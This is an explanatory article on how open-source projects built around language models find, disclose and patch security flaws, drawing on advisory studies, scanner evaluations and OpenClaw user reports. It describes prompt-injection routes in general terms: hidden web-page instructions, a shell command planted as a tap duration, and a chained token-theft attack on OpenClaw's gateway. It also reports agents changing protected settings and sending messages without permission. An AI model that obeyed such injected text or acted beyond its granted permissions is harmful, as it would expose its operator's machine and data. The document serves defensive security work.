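# How open-source communities find and fix security flaws in language-model-based software

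## What does an open-source security fix involve?

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and change. A project's maintainers can accept changes to its code and publish releases, and in many projects they are volunteers. In the past few years, many open-source projects have been built around language models, which are systems that produce text in reply to text. Language-model-based software either runs a language model or passes a model's output to other code. It includes chat windows, model servers, and assistants that send email or edit files by themselves. Like other software, it has security flaws, or vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an outsider read data, alter it, or crash or take over the machine. Fixing a flaw involves finding it, telling the right people, correcting the code, and getting the correction onto every computer that runs the program.

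### The parts of language-model-based software

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. Suppose someone asks an agent to research a topic on the web and publish a short post about it. The agent's code first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read, from standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available actions. If the model's output contains a correctly formatted request for an action, such as a web search, the code extracts the request and runs the search. The code then adds the pages it found to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a finished post and the code publishes it.

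Search results bring text from strangers into this loop, which then turns the model's text into commands. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* works through much the same task for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Instructions hidden in a web page can lead the agent to run malicious commands, or to read secrets and publish them in the post. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model treats text it reads as an instruction and departs from its task. Prompt injection is harder to patch than a coding mistake, but the loop also consists of ordinary programs, and any of them can contain coding mistakes.

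An inference server, such as vLLM or llama.cpp, loads the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and answers requests to the model. An agent framework, such as LangChain, is a library or platform for building agents. LangChain's *Security policy* says the framework's ready-made connections reach file systems, databases and other programs. An MCP server offers tools or data to a model through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says that every new data source had needed its own custom connection. The specification, *Model Context Protocol* (2025), calls the application that opens the connection the host, and a client inside the host talks to the server. GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code, publishes an MCP server that lets a model work with code repositories. The interface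 is the part the user sees, such as the Web UI, a chat page that comes with llama.cpp.

### From discovery to installation

A user, an auditor, an academic or a maintainer may find a flaw. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* separates finders who use the software from those who come across it in other work. Users have a reason to stay involved until the flaw is fixed, while an outside researcher may report it and leave. Some finders never report the flaw, and the foundation notes that money is sometimes the reason.

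Anyone reporting a flaw should do so privately, and needs an address to send the report to. Projects usually give one in a file named SECURITY.md. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* warns that where there is none, finders search the project's history for email addresses, and reports get lost or end up in public. GitHub also offers a private reporting form, but its pages disagree on whether maintainers are notified of reports by default. The documentation says they are notified immediately, while GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* says they get no notification until they change a setting.

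The maintainers then triage the report, deciding whether it describes a vulnerability. Under OpenSSF's definition, a vulnerability compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. Otherwise, the report describes an ordinary bug, a feature request or intended behaviour. Maintainers also need to reproduce the problem. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* requires a working proof of concept (a script or file that triggers the flaw) and bars reports written entirely by AI.

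Scope rules stop other reports at this step, which can surprise operators. The llama.cpp maintainers do not accept Web UI bugs as vulnerabilities, nor server bugs that only let an attacker make the service unavailable, and they ask people to report both as public issues. OpenClaw's developers assume that each gateway, the program at the centre of an installation, has one trusted operator, so the software does not protect users who share a gateway from each other. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure* excludes prompt injection "without demonstrated exploitability". Excluded behaviour can still be harmful, but the rules determine who is responsible for dealing with it.

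Once the maintainers confirm a vulnerability, they write a patch (a code change that removes it), sometimes with the finder's help. They normally do this in private, because attackers can read public changes too. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, by the blogger jefftk, describes a case in which only the fix itself was public, and the people involved had agreed to keep quiet about its importance for a few days. An outsider noticed the change, worked out what it meant and posted the news.

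Keeping a patch private makes it harder to review. In review, someone other than the patch's author checks that the change closes the flaw and breaks nothing else. Fewer people see a private patch, and according to OpenSSF, GitHub's private workspaces can't access a project's automated tests, so maintainers must run them by hand. The person who found the flaw is a useful reviewer because, as GitHub notes, finders often know ways around a fix that maintainers miss.

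When no good patch is ready in time, OpenSSF prefers a partial patch, clearly labeled as partial, to none. If even that is impossible, it recommends publishing the flaw with any available workarounds. In January 2026, a flaw in llama.cpp became public without a fix. The server accepted a number from incoming requests without checking whether it was negative, and a negative value could corrupt memory and perhaps let the sender run code. The Linux distribution Debian's *Bug#1125060* (2026) reproduces the notice, which stated that no fix existed at the time of publication.

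When a patch passes review, a maintainer merges it into the project's main code. Most users are still unprotected at that point because they run a packaged version built before the merge. The merge also makes the change public, so an attacker can study it before users have a fixed version to install. For this reason, vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* has the team develop the fix, draft the security notice, publish a release that contains the fix, and then publish the notice, with as little time as possible between the first public information and the release. A release can still be delayed if the only person with publishing rights is away. OpenSSF advises releasing between Monday and Wednesday, and away from holidays, so that users can update during working hours.

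The notice, called a security advisory, names the flaw, the affected versions and the fixed version, if there is one. Most serious flaws also receive a CVE, a public identifier for one disclosed flaw, which the maintainers request from an organisation authorised to assign them. GitHub is one such organisation and puts the wait at one to three days. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45001*, for instance, reports that versions of OpenClaw before 2026.4.20 let a manipulated model change protected settings. A CWE, by contrast, is an entry in a catalogue of types of programming weakness. Integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it, is one such type, and many CVEs belong to it.

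Projects sometimes skip this step and release a fix without marking it as a security matter, so users have no special reason to install it quickly. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues) describes an example from open-source software in general, CVE-2021-3538. The developers received the report in March 2018 and had a patch that October, but the flaw was not publicly disclosed until June 2021.

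Advisories matter most to people who never read the project's own pages. Downstream projects depend on another project's package or have copied its code, so their maintainers must take in the fixed version and publish their own release. GitHub's Dependabot tool reads advisories and alerts developers whose projects use an affected package. It cannot alert them to a flaw that has no advisory, and copied code may not appear in the list of packages that such a tool checks. When a flaw in how llama.cpp reads model files became public in July 2025, the llama.cpp developers had already corrected it. Debian distributes its own package of the program, which still needed the correction, so it opened *Bug#1109124* (2025) at severity "grave". To shorten the wait for downstream fixes, the maintainers of vLLM may privately warn organisations that ship their software, typically a few days before they release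 a fix for a serious flaw.

In the last step, the operator of each running copy of the software installs the update. Tim Willis of Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, writes about software in general that a vulnerability is fixed for the end user only when that user has downloaded and installed the update (Willis, 2025). A server also has to restart, because a program already in memory keeps running the old code. An operator may not have heard of the flaw, may fear that the new version will break something, or may have forgotten that the copy exists. Maintainers can ease only the fear of breakage, and OpenSSF asks them to keep security patches free of changes that would force users to rewrite their own programs.

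### Coordinated disclosure and the 90 days

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and giving the maintainers a set time to fix it before the details become public. The embargo is the period of secrecy while they prepare the fix. Under the template in CNCF TAG Security's *Embargo Policy*, people who know of a flaw may not publish it, share it or hint at it before the agreed date.

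Developers customarily have 90 days to fix a reported flaw before its details are published. Under one version of this rule, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch released within the 90 days gives users 30 days to install it before Project Zero publishes the details. A patch on day 47 therefore leads to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 leads to publication on day 113. If no patch exists on day 90, Project Zero normally publishes the details that day, though a developer who is nearly finished can ask for two more weeks. If attackers are already using the flaw, the developer gets seven days instead of 90.

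Other groups set different disclosure deadlines. OpenSSF lists 45 days for the coordination centre CERT/CC and a maximum of 14 for a private mailing list of Linux distributors. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30902* (2026) lists 120 days for the llama.cpp developers, from 22 May to 19 September 2026. These lengths are conventions that finders and maintainers can negotiate. Having some deadline is less negotiable because, according to OpenSSF, many suppliers without one left their users exposed.

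During an embargo, users cannot defend themselves against a flaw they have not heard of, but once it ends, every attacker can read about it. Secrecy is the better choice only if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call this the presumption that discovery is scarce, and cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of undisclosed flaws each year. Spread evenly over the year, that is roughly 1.4% in 90 days, a risk most maintainers would accept in return for time to write a sound patch. The presumption is less safe now that people use language models to find flaws. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba are now reported more than once.

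### Three meanings of "fix"

The fixes described so far are changes to code, such as a check that rejects the negative number in llama.cpp. A change like this, if correct, blocks the faulty input every time, and anyone can test whether it does.

A fix can also be a change to a default setting, the value a program uses when the operator has not chosen one. For example, developers can change a server that accepts connections from anywhere so that it accepts them only from its own machine by default. New installations then start with the safer setting. An older installation may keep the previous value after an update if its configuration file already contains it, and an operator who needs remote access can switch the setting back. Some projects leave operators to apply the safer values themselves. OpenClaw's documentation provides "hardened baselines" that keep the gateway local and restrict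 the agent's tools, but these help only the operators who copy them into place.

A fix can also involve changing the language model itself. Its developer can train it further, or an operator can replace it with another model, so that planted instructions are followed less often. This can reduce how often an attack succeeds, but reviewers cannot confirm that the weakness is gone by inspecting code. The maintainers of an agent framework or inference server often cannot make such a change because the model comes from someone else.

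One OpenClaw flaw involved both the code and the model. The program let a model edit the agent's configuration, and a guard in the code blocked edits to protected settings, which the developers listed by hand. They did not keep the list up to date as the configuration grew. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, an entry in a public database of security advisories, a model under prompt injection could therefore change settings that controlled command execution or credential forwarding, and the changes could survive a restart. Repairing the guard blocks these edits for every model, but it does not make a model less likely to follow instructions in a web page, and the agent can still misuse any tool its operator lets it use.

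## What kinds of flaws do these projects have?

Unlike the OpenClaw flaw, most disclosed flaws in language-model-based software seem to need only a gap in the code. The best recent evidence comes from *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), which collected 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026.

GitHub's database has no field that marks software as built around a language model, so the researchers searched the advisories for words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp". They found that, of the 133 affected packages, 84 exist to run or coordinate language models, 16 are general tools that often appear alongside them, such as databases, and 33 have little to do with language models. Those 33 packages account for 35 of the 295 advisories, and the counts of coding weaknesses below include those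 advisories.

### Coding weaknesses in the advisories

The advisories carry 99 different CWE labels. The most common is code injection, used 24 times, in which a program runs input as code. Unsafe deserialization, used 22 times, occurs when a program rebuilds objects from data it has received, and specially made data can cause it to run the sender's code. vLLM had a flaw of this type. Command injection, in which input becomes part of an operating system command, has two overlapping labels, used 22 and 19 times.

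The label for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker's script run in another user's browser, appears 19 times, and the one for path traversal appears 18 times. In path traversal, a file name supplied from outside leads the program out of the folder it should stay in. The rest of the ten most common labels cover database injection and three ways to exhaust a machine's memory or processing time. All of these are well-known problems in ordinary web software.

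These figures count labels, and one advisory can carry several, so their sum is not the number of flaws. Roughly two-thirds of the entries are rated high or critical severity in GitHub's records. About four in five entries had a fix when the researchers collected them. The exact share is unclear because the rows of their table add up to 296 entries, one more than the dataset contains.

Shifat and colleagues conclude that language-model-based software has inherited known types of coding weakness, and they found no evidence of a new type. The counts support the first claim well, so the code scanners and review habits developers already use for injection and deserialization should work here too.

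The counts are weaker evidence that no new kinds of flaws have appeared. People who file advisories pick the nearest entry in the existing catalogue, so they would tend to record a new kind of flaw under an old name. The catalogue already has an entry, CWE-1426, for software that uses a model's output without checking it properly. An advisory with that label would count as an established weakness, even though the mistake is impossible without a model.

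### The OWASP categories

CWE labels describe the mistake in the code. To describe the model's part in an attack, Shifat and colleagues used the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks in software that uses language models. The list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes security guidance. The researchers drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 whose packages run language models or commonly support them. Two of them read each advisory and independently assigned it one or more categories from the 2025 edition of the list. Their choices agreed well, and they settled the differences by discussion.

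| OWASP category (2025) | What it covers | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data, tools or dependencies | 44 |
| Excessive agency | A model with too much autonomy or too many permissions | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input that changes what the model does | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Exposure of private data | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | Use that exhausts resources or runs up costs | 17 |
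| Improper output handling | Software that uses model output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training data or stored data | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical indexes used to search text | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | Exposure of the model's standing instructions | 0 |
| Misinformation | False output that appears credible | 0 |

The 44% for supply chain is based on OWASP's category, which is much wider than the usual meaning of "supply chain attack", in which someone tampers with a package before others download it. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* covers threats to training data, models and the platforms that run them, as well as ordinary flaws in dependencies. Shifat and colleagues also applied the category to mistakes in plugins and in the software that connects a model to other programs. One of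 their examples is a code injection flaw in spacy-llm, a library for using language models in text processing, which nobody had tampered with. Nearly every package in GitHub's database could be a dependency of something else, so readers can infer little from the label about how an attack works.

Of the 100 advisories, 37 fall into more than one category. Supply chain and excessive agency occur together in 12, typically where a faulty component could also run things. Prompt injection occurs with improper output handling in 10 advisories and with excessive agency in 10, and all three occur together in seven. In those seven, hostile text changes the model's output, and the software passes that output unchecked to something that can act on it.

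OWASP has since revised its list. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition keeps prompt injection first, moves excessive agency from sixth to third, just ahead of supply chain, and drops improper output handling from fifth to last. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) describes this edition as the first in which the editors tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection can reasonably rank first even though only 18 of the 100 advisories involve it, because the list ranks risks by how serious they are for people who run these applications. Scope rules like LangChain's can also keep reports of prompt injection from becoming advisories.

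### One flaw under both schemes

A flaw in ios-simulator-mcp shows how the two schemes divide up the same attack. This program is an MCP server that lets a model operate a simulated iPhone, which developers use to test apps. One of its tools taps the screen at coordinates the model supplies. The model can also specify how long to press and which simulated device to use.

Before version 1.3.3, the server inserted these values into a line of text and passed it to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. A shell treats some punctuation marks as the end of one command and the start of another. CIRCL's *GHSA-6F6R-M9PV-67JW* (2025), a Luxembourg incident response centre's copy of the GitHub advisory, credits security researcher Liran Tal with disclosing the problem.

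Suppose a developer asks an agent to test an app that displays messages from strangers. One message says to tap the screen and gives a shell command as the "duration" of the tap. If the model obeys, it sends the server an ordinary-looking request with the command in the duration field. The server pastes that text into its own command line, and the shell runs the stranger's command on the developer's computer.

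The advisory's only CWE label is CWE-78, operating-system command injection. The label helps whoever repairs the server, because it identifies a known mistake with a known remedy. OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025), which records an almost identical flaw in another MCP server, recommends a different function that sets the command in advance and passes the values separately, so the shell never interprets them as commands. But the label would be the same if the attacker had typed the command into a web form. It doesn't record that a model chose the value, or that the attacker needed no connection to the server and only had to place text where the model would read it.

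The OWASP categories describe that route. Shifat and colleagues label the other server's flaw with prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency, and they cite ios-simulator-mcp as a second example of the same route. These labels do not identify the faulty line of code, and some of the problems they describe remain after the patch. Version 1.3.3 prevents the model's values from being run as shell commands, but a hostile message might still cause the model to tap the wrong button.

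This is the basis for the study's other conclusion, that advisory records do not show the model's part in an attack. Their written descriptions sometimes do, however. *CVE-2025-52573 Detail*, the entry for ios-simulator-mcp in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), mentions prompt injection in its description, but a tool that sorts entries by their labels will find only CWE-78. NVD's *CVE-2025-54994 Detail*, the entry for the other server, leaves prompt injection out of the description too and mentions only "untrusted user input".

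The two flaws also have very different severity ratings, although Tal disclosed both and they involve the same coding mistake and the same route through the model. GitHub's record lists the ios-simulator-mcp flaw as moderate, on the assumption that an attacker needs local access and some action by a user. It lists the other flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10, on the assumption that anyone on the network can attack without a user's help.

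The records do not explain the gap. One plausible reason is that the scoring systems have no obvious category for an attacker who writes text for someone else's model to read. The attacker may be far away, but the attack takes effect only when an agent on the victim's machine reads the text. The critical rating is also puzzling because the tool in that server accepts a single value, which the code declares to be a number. This check should reject a value containing a command, and the advisory does not explain how an attacker would get past it. The descriptions are worth reading alongside the severity ratings when deciding which of these flaws to patch first.

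### Why an earlier study ranked the flaws differently

*SoK: Understanding Vulnerabilities in the Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a different order in an older and larger dataset of 529 flaws in 75 projects, all reported between January 2023 and October 2024. The data predate MCP, which appeared in late 2024, and most of today's agent software.

The researchers selected popular, actively maintained repositories on GitHub and searched for their flaws in public databases, reports from four security companies, and huntr, a platform that offers rewards for finding flaws in AI software. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, 597 candidates remained, 397 of them from huntr. Two researchers independently labelled the cause of each flaw, and a third settled disagreements. The team kept the 529 flaws that had enough detail. Of these, 300 had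 fixes, though some of the fixes failed.

Wang and colleagues attribute 45.7% of the flaws to improper control of resources and 25.1% to improper neutralization, which means failing to make text safe before another program interprets it. Faulty access control accounts for another 12.3%. In one case, people removed from an organisation's account on the platform Lunary could still edit the organisation's prompts with their old login tokens.

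More than half of the "resource control" flaws, 130 of 242, are path traversal, which is a problem with file access rather than memory or processing power. For example, an attacker could upload an archive to TorchServe, a program for serving models, with file names that led outside the intended folder, and the server would write the files there.

The group also includes unsafe deserialization. Some model files use Python's pickle format, which can run code when loaded, so loading a stranger's model can mean running that stranger's code. Shifat and colleagues discuss both types separately from injection but do not group them with every other resource-control problem.

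| Type of flaw | Group in Wang and colleagues | Flaws | Group in Shifat and colleagues | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, including cross-site scripting | Improper neutralization | 133 | Injection | 95 |
| Path traversal | Resource control | 130 | Unsafe handling of untrusted data | 18 |
| Unsafe deserialization | Resource control | 27 | Unsafe handling of untrusted data | 22 |

(The 95 injection labels are the sum of five entries among the ten most common, so the true total may be higher.)

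With the large group broken up, injection also narrowly leads in the older data, with 133 flaws to 130 for path traversal. The grouping therefore explains much but not all of the difference in rank. Sorting the ten most common labels from the GitHub advisories into Wang and colleagues' groups still leaves injection ahead, by 95 to 77. Path traversal was much more common in the older set, where it made up about a quarter of all flaws.

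Part of the reason may be that so many of those flaws were reported through one platform and in a few projects. Four projects (AnythingLLM, MLflow, Lunary and PaddlePaddle) account for 178 of the 529, or about a third. With reports this concentrated, a habit among bounty hunters or a weak file-handling routine in one program can change the ranking for the whole field. The two studies therefore don't establish a trend in which developers fixed their path handling and became careless about injection.

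The older study also found 28 flaws that do carry CWE-1426, the label for unchecked model output. Its examples of this pattern include a LangChain component that had a model write a database query and then ran the result unchecked, so a hostile prompt could read or delete data. LlamaIndex, another framework, did the same with Python code. The path from prompt to output to execution is the same as in ios-simulator-mcp, but CWE-1426 records part of the model's role if the person choosing the label thinks to use it.

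### Flaws that the counts miss

Counts are even less settled for MCP software. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched for CVE records published up to February 2026 that mention MCP. They found 119 and kept 24, since most of the others used "MCP" for unrelated things in chip design and industrial control. Command injection, path traversal and remote code execution (any flaw that lets an outsider run code) account for 16 of the 24. They attribute 18 to a failure to check input. The two larger studies also found these types of flaw, but with only 24 cases here, a few new reports could change which types are most common.

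The dates are too rough to show a trend. Twenty of the 24 records give only a year, and the researchers dated these 1 January. They acknowledge that this largely explains the peak of 14 flaws in January 2025 on their chart.

The dataset is also incomplete. Neither of the two command injection flaws that Tal disclosed is among the 24, although He and colleagues write that their filter retained all known high-severity cases from public advisories. Both flaws received CVEs in 2025 with descriptions that mention MCP, and one is rated 9.3.

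All three datasets contain only flaws that someone found, reported and disclosed, and each of those steps favours some types over others. Bounty hunters look where there are rewards. Bugs that a project's scope rules exclude may never become advisories; llama.cpp's rules, for example, exclude server outages. If a project fixes a flaw without disclosing it, it won't appear in the datasets. He and colleagues rate 21 of their 24 flaws as high or critical, but that share may be misleading because people may not bother to request a CVE for a minor problem.

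For the same reasons, a zero in these tables is weak evidence of safety. Shifat and colleagues found no advisories about leaked system prompts and suggest that reporting practices may be the cause. Wang and colleagues selected 567 repositories to search and ended up with flaws in 75 projects. The rest may have better code, or nobody may have examined them closely. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to pick projects at random, including ones with no advisories, and examine them all with the same effort. None of the three studies did this, so their figures cannot show how many flaws remain or which projects are safest.

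## Who finds the flaws, and does open review help?

Anyone can read open-source code, but finding a flaw usually takes hours of deliberate work, and people need a reason to do it. Bounty hunters work for rewards and auditors for a fee, while users mostly run into problems by accident. These groups also look in different places.

### Who does the looking

Bounty hunters supplied most of the early data on security flaws in language-model-based software. About two-thirds of the candidate flaws that Wang and colleagues collected came from huntr, a bug bounty platform. A huntr report describes the flaw, demonstrates it, explains its impact and points to the faulty code. The hunter, the platform's administrators and the project's maintainers can discuss the report in comments, which sometimes cover how to fix the flaw.

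Another 143 candidates came from GitHub's advisory database and the main CVE list, and 57 from the security firms HiddenLayer, JFrog, Protect AI and Oligo. The figure of 57 probably understates the firms' work, because the researchers discarded 326 of Protect AI's 392 reports as duplicates but none of huntr's. They presumably credited huntr with any flaw that appeared in both places. The huntr data end on 5 October 2024, so the platform's share could be quite different now.

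Commissioned auditors examine the projects a client chooses. In late 2024, Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on open-source software, had the security firm Ada Logics audit 25 popular AI projects, including LangChain, llama.cpp and Ollama. Korczynski and Korczynski, who carried out the audit, first asked how people would deploy each project, whom it had to trust and which parts received input from strangers. They then read each project's code for four hours, or 100 hours in total, and found 10 flaws specific to AI software, such as prompt injection.

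One of the 10 flaws was in an application that answers questions about documents users upload. A hostile document could make the model give harmful health advice or leave out what the other documents said. The auditors could demonstrate the harm but could not identify a line of code that caused it. They found the flaw by thinking about what the application was for, and a search for known coding mistakes would have missed it.

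For one project, they also set up fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Once someone has written the test program, fuzzing can continue without them. It went on to find nearly 50 bugs in that project, at least 10 of them relevant to security.

Academics more often look for patterns across many projects, or across many flaws in one project. Several of the studies below are examples. Academics may also find new flaws as they work, which they have to disclose like anyone else.

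AI systems now find flaws too. An agent reads the code, identifies a possible flaw, and tries to build an input that triggers it to confirm that the flaw is real. Lbath and colleagues conclude that by October 2025 such agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human help.

Across all software, 268 CVE records from 2025 credit an AI system with the discovery, as do 2,290 from January to October 2026. The 2026 figure is still under 3% of all records, but it is a minimum, because most records name no tool and a person who found a flaw with a language model may have credited only themselves. The records that credit an AI system were about as likely to be rated high or critical as other records from the same organisations, so these systems are not finding only trivial problems.

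### Where OpenClaw's flaws were

OpenClaw is the best-documented case of many people examining one of these projects at once. Its developer released it under another name in November 2025. Within weeks of its relaunch as OpenClaw in January 2026, it gained more than 200,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects as bookmarks. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April, more than Shifat and colleagues found for 133 packages in a year.

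The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February, about four a day. Another 150 followed by the end of that month, about twelve a day, while the maintainers were still merging patches for the first batch. Between the start of March and 15 April, 247 more arrived, about five a day.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the total had reached 602 by 15 May. If the two counts are comparable, new advisories were still appearing at more than four a day.

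Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by the part of OpenClaw they affect and compared the full set with a February snapshot of 190.

| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | February snapshot | By 15 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who is calling | 40 | 121 |
| Message channels | Receive messages from apps such as Telegram and Slack | 35 | 119 |
| Command approval | Decides which shell commands may run | 46 | 77 |
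| Tool dispatch | Passes the model's requests to tools | 40 | 69 |
| Sandbox | Confines tools so that they cannot reach the whole machine | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | Add abilities, often written by other people | 7 | 28 |
| Model context | Holds the text that the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Host system, model provider and links between agents | Connect the agent to the machine, the model and other agents | 0 | 6 |

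The gateway had the most advisories and the most serious ones, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three weaknesses that an attacker could have combined. A tool call from the model could make OpenClaw connect to an address the attacker chose and send its access token there. With that token, the attacker could log in to the real gateway and add entries to the list of approved commands. OpenClaw would then run the attacker's command on the user's computer.

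None of the three would have allowed this on its own, and each rested on an assumption that made sense within its part of the program. For instance, someone who reviewed only the list of approved commands might have accepted that a logged-in operator could edit it. A reviewer had to follow the whole route from the model to the shell to see the danger.

Many of the channel flaws came from the same mistake. A messaging app gives each user a permanent ID, but users can usually change their display name or username. OpenClaw lets an operator list the people who may give the agent instructions, and its code for several apps accepted a matching name as well as a matching ID. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, if the operator had listed "alice", a stranger could get past the check by changing their display name to "alice".

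This mistake accounts for 13 of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot. OpenClaw connects to 15 messaging services, and developers wrote the code for each one separately, with no shared way to check identity. The maintainers fixed the mistake mostly by deleting the code that accepted names. For Telegram, they also had to write a tool that converted the usernames in existing lists to permanent IDs. Without it, the update would have locked out people the operator had approved.

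The command approval system had a different weakness. It checked a command's text, but a shell and the programs it runs accept many ways of writing the same command, and finders kept discovering versions that the system misinterpreted. In one case, the system blocked a dangerous option by its full name, but the program receiving the command also accepted shortened names. The maintainers patched three bypasses of this type between 22 and 24 February.

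Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text that the model reads. Most of the flaws people reported in OpenClaw were in the ordinary code around the model, as in the wider set of advisories. The model still plays a part in some of those cases, such as the gateway attack, which begins with a tool call by the model.

### What scanners catch and miss

Finders can also use static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. One common method traces untrusted data from sources, where it enters, to sinks, where it could do harm, such as a function that runs shell commands. The person who writes the rules marks the sources and sinks, and the analyser looks for a path from a source to a sink with no safety check along it. GitHub's analyser, CodeQL, turns a project's code into a database and searches it with one query for each type of flaw.

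In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran two analysers, CodeQL and Joern, on 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python, and a Cisco scanner on some of them. They found at least one weakness in 191 of the servers (86%), counting scanner findings that they matched to a CWE entry. Not all of these findings were confirmed by maintainers or working attacks, so some of the 191 servers may have been counted because of false alarms.

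An MCP server is fairly convenient to analyse in this way. Kumar and colleagues treat any program that connects to the server as untrusted, so tracing can begin where a request arrives. They do not examine how prompt injection affects the model that sends the request, because a hostile value affects the server in the same way whether it came from a person or a model.

In an agent, text from a web page goes into the model's prompt and a command comes out. No line of code copies one into the other, so an analyser that follows variables cannot trace the text past the call to the model. A rule that marks everything the model produces as untrusted would flag nearly every tool call, because agents are built to run tools at the model's request. The flagged calls would include those with adequate protection that the analyser does not recognise.

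Model files cause a different problem, because the code may show that the program loads a file without showing whether it came from the operator or a stranger. If the file is malicious, the dangerous step may happen inside the library that reads it, which the analyser may not examine. A check on the file's origin would at least give the analyser something to look for, but Korczynski and Korczynski found no project among their 25 that verified outside data with a checksum, signature or record of origin.

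Zhang and colleagues tested how well scanners perform on a real agent. For each of the 602 OpenClaw advisories, they tried to find the commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed the flaw, so that they could scan the affected files as they were just before the fix. They could not recover the commit for 130 advisories, and another 26 had no JavaScript or TypeScript code to scan. The remaining 446 form a test set called OpenClawBench.

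The paper's account of this recovery is inconsistent. The main text implies that the researchers recovered commits for 472 advisories, but according to the appendix, only 365 had a link to a commit. By that count, 237 should lack a link, but the appendix explains only 129 missing links. It is therefore unclear how the researchers arrived at the test set, although its size is clear.

They then ran CodeQL and a second analyser, Semgrep, each with its standard rules, and afterwards added rules written for agents. They based the new rules on 229 advisories published before 1 April 2026 and tested them on 217 published on or after that date, which they had not seen while writing the rules.

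| Scanner | Later advisories detected, standard rules | With the added agent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

Together, the two sets of standard rules detected only 68 of the 217 flaws. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the rules having been written for ordinary web applications. The difference between the standard and added rules is clearest for flaws in which a link on the disk leads the program out of a permitted folder. Semgrep's standard rules detected none of the 15 flaws of this type in the full test set, and the added rules detected 13.

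The scoring was generous, however, because a scanner received credit for any alarm in any file that the fix had changed, even if the alarm was about something else. A rule that raised an alarm on every file would therefore have scored 100%. The researchers scored this way because a fix often rearranges the code around a flaw, so requiring an exact match would miss valid detections. But the test set contains no matching samples of safe code, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from rules that raise more alarms.

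A separate check suggests false alarms are a serious problem. On the full OpenClaw code from June 2026, Semgrep with the added rules raised 3,473 alarms outside test files, and CodeQL raised 3,756. A reviewer inspected 25 from each and found that three in each sample matched the pattern their rule described. At that rate, a maintainer would read about eight alarms to find one worth pursuing, and even that one might not be exploitable. All six matches came from narrow rules, while the rules that raised the most alarms produced none in the sample. A project could start with the narrow rules and leave the broad ones to auditors with time to sort through the results.

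Some of CodeQL's standard queries were also too slow for a program this large. On the full OpenClaw code, 21 of the 104 did not finish within four hours, including the one that traces data into commands. Zhang and colleagues think an agent has many more paths from sources to sinks than the web servers these queries were designed for.

Some flaws are hard for a scanner to recognise. The guard on OpenClaw's protected settings, described earlier, failed because the developers had not kept its list up to date. An incomplete list looks the same as a complete one unless the reader knows what the list should contain. Even with the added rules, CodeQL detected only half of the 16 flaws labelled as incomplete blocklists in OpenClawBench. For flaws like these, a project still needs a person who knows what the software is supposed to prevent.

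### What OpenClaw's users noticed

Most users never run a scanner or read the code, but they see how the software behaves on their own machines. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines more than 25,000 posts from 13 OpenClaw-related forums on Reddit, written between January and July 2026. Two language models screened the posts, and the researchers read the 1,218 that both selected. Of these, 162 described a concrete security concern. The researchers also read 358 issues that carried a security label in OpenClaw's GitHub repository, and about half (180) described a concrete concern.

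Users mostly wrote about settings and what the agent did. They described gateways that anyone on the internet could reach, passwords in plain text files, sandboxes that were switched off and agents that kept no record of their actions. One user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and reported that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another left an agent running overnight, and it got stuck repeating a failed task and used about two million tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) in six hours.

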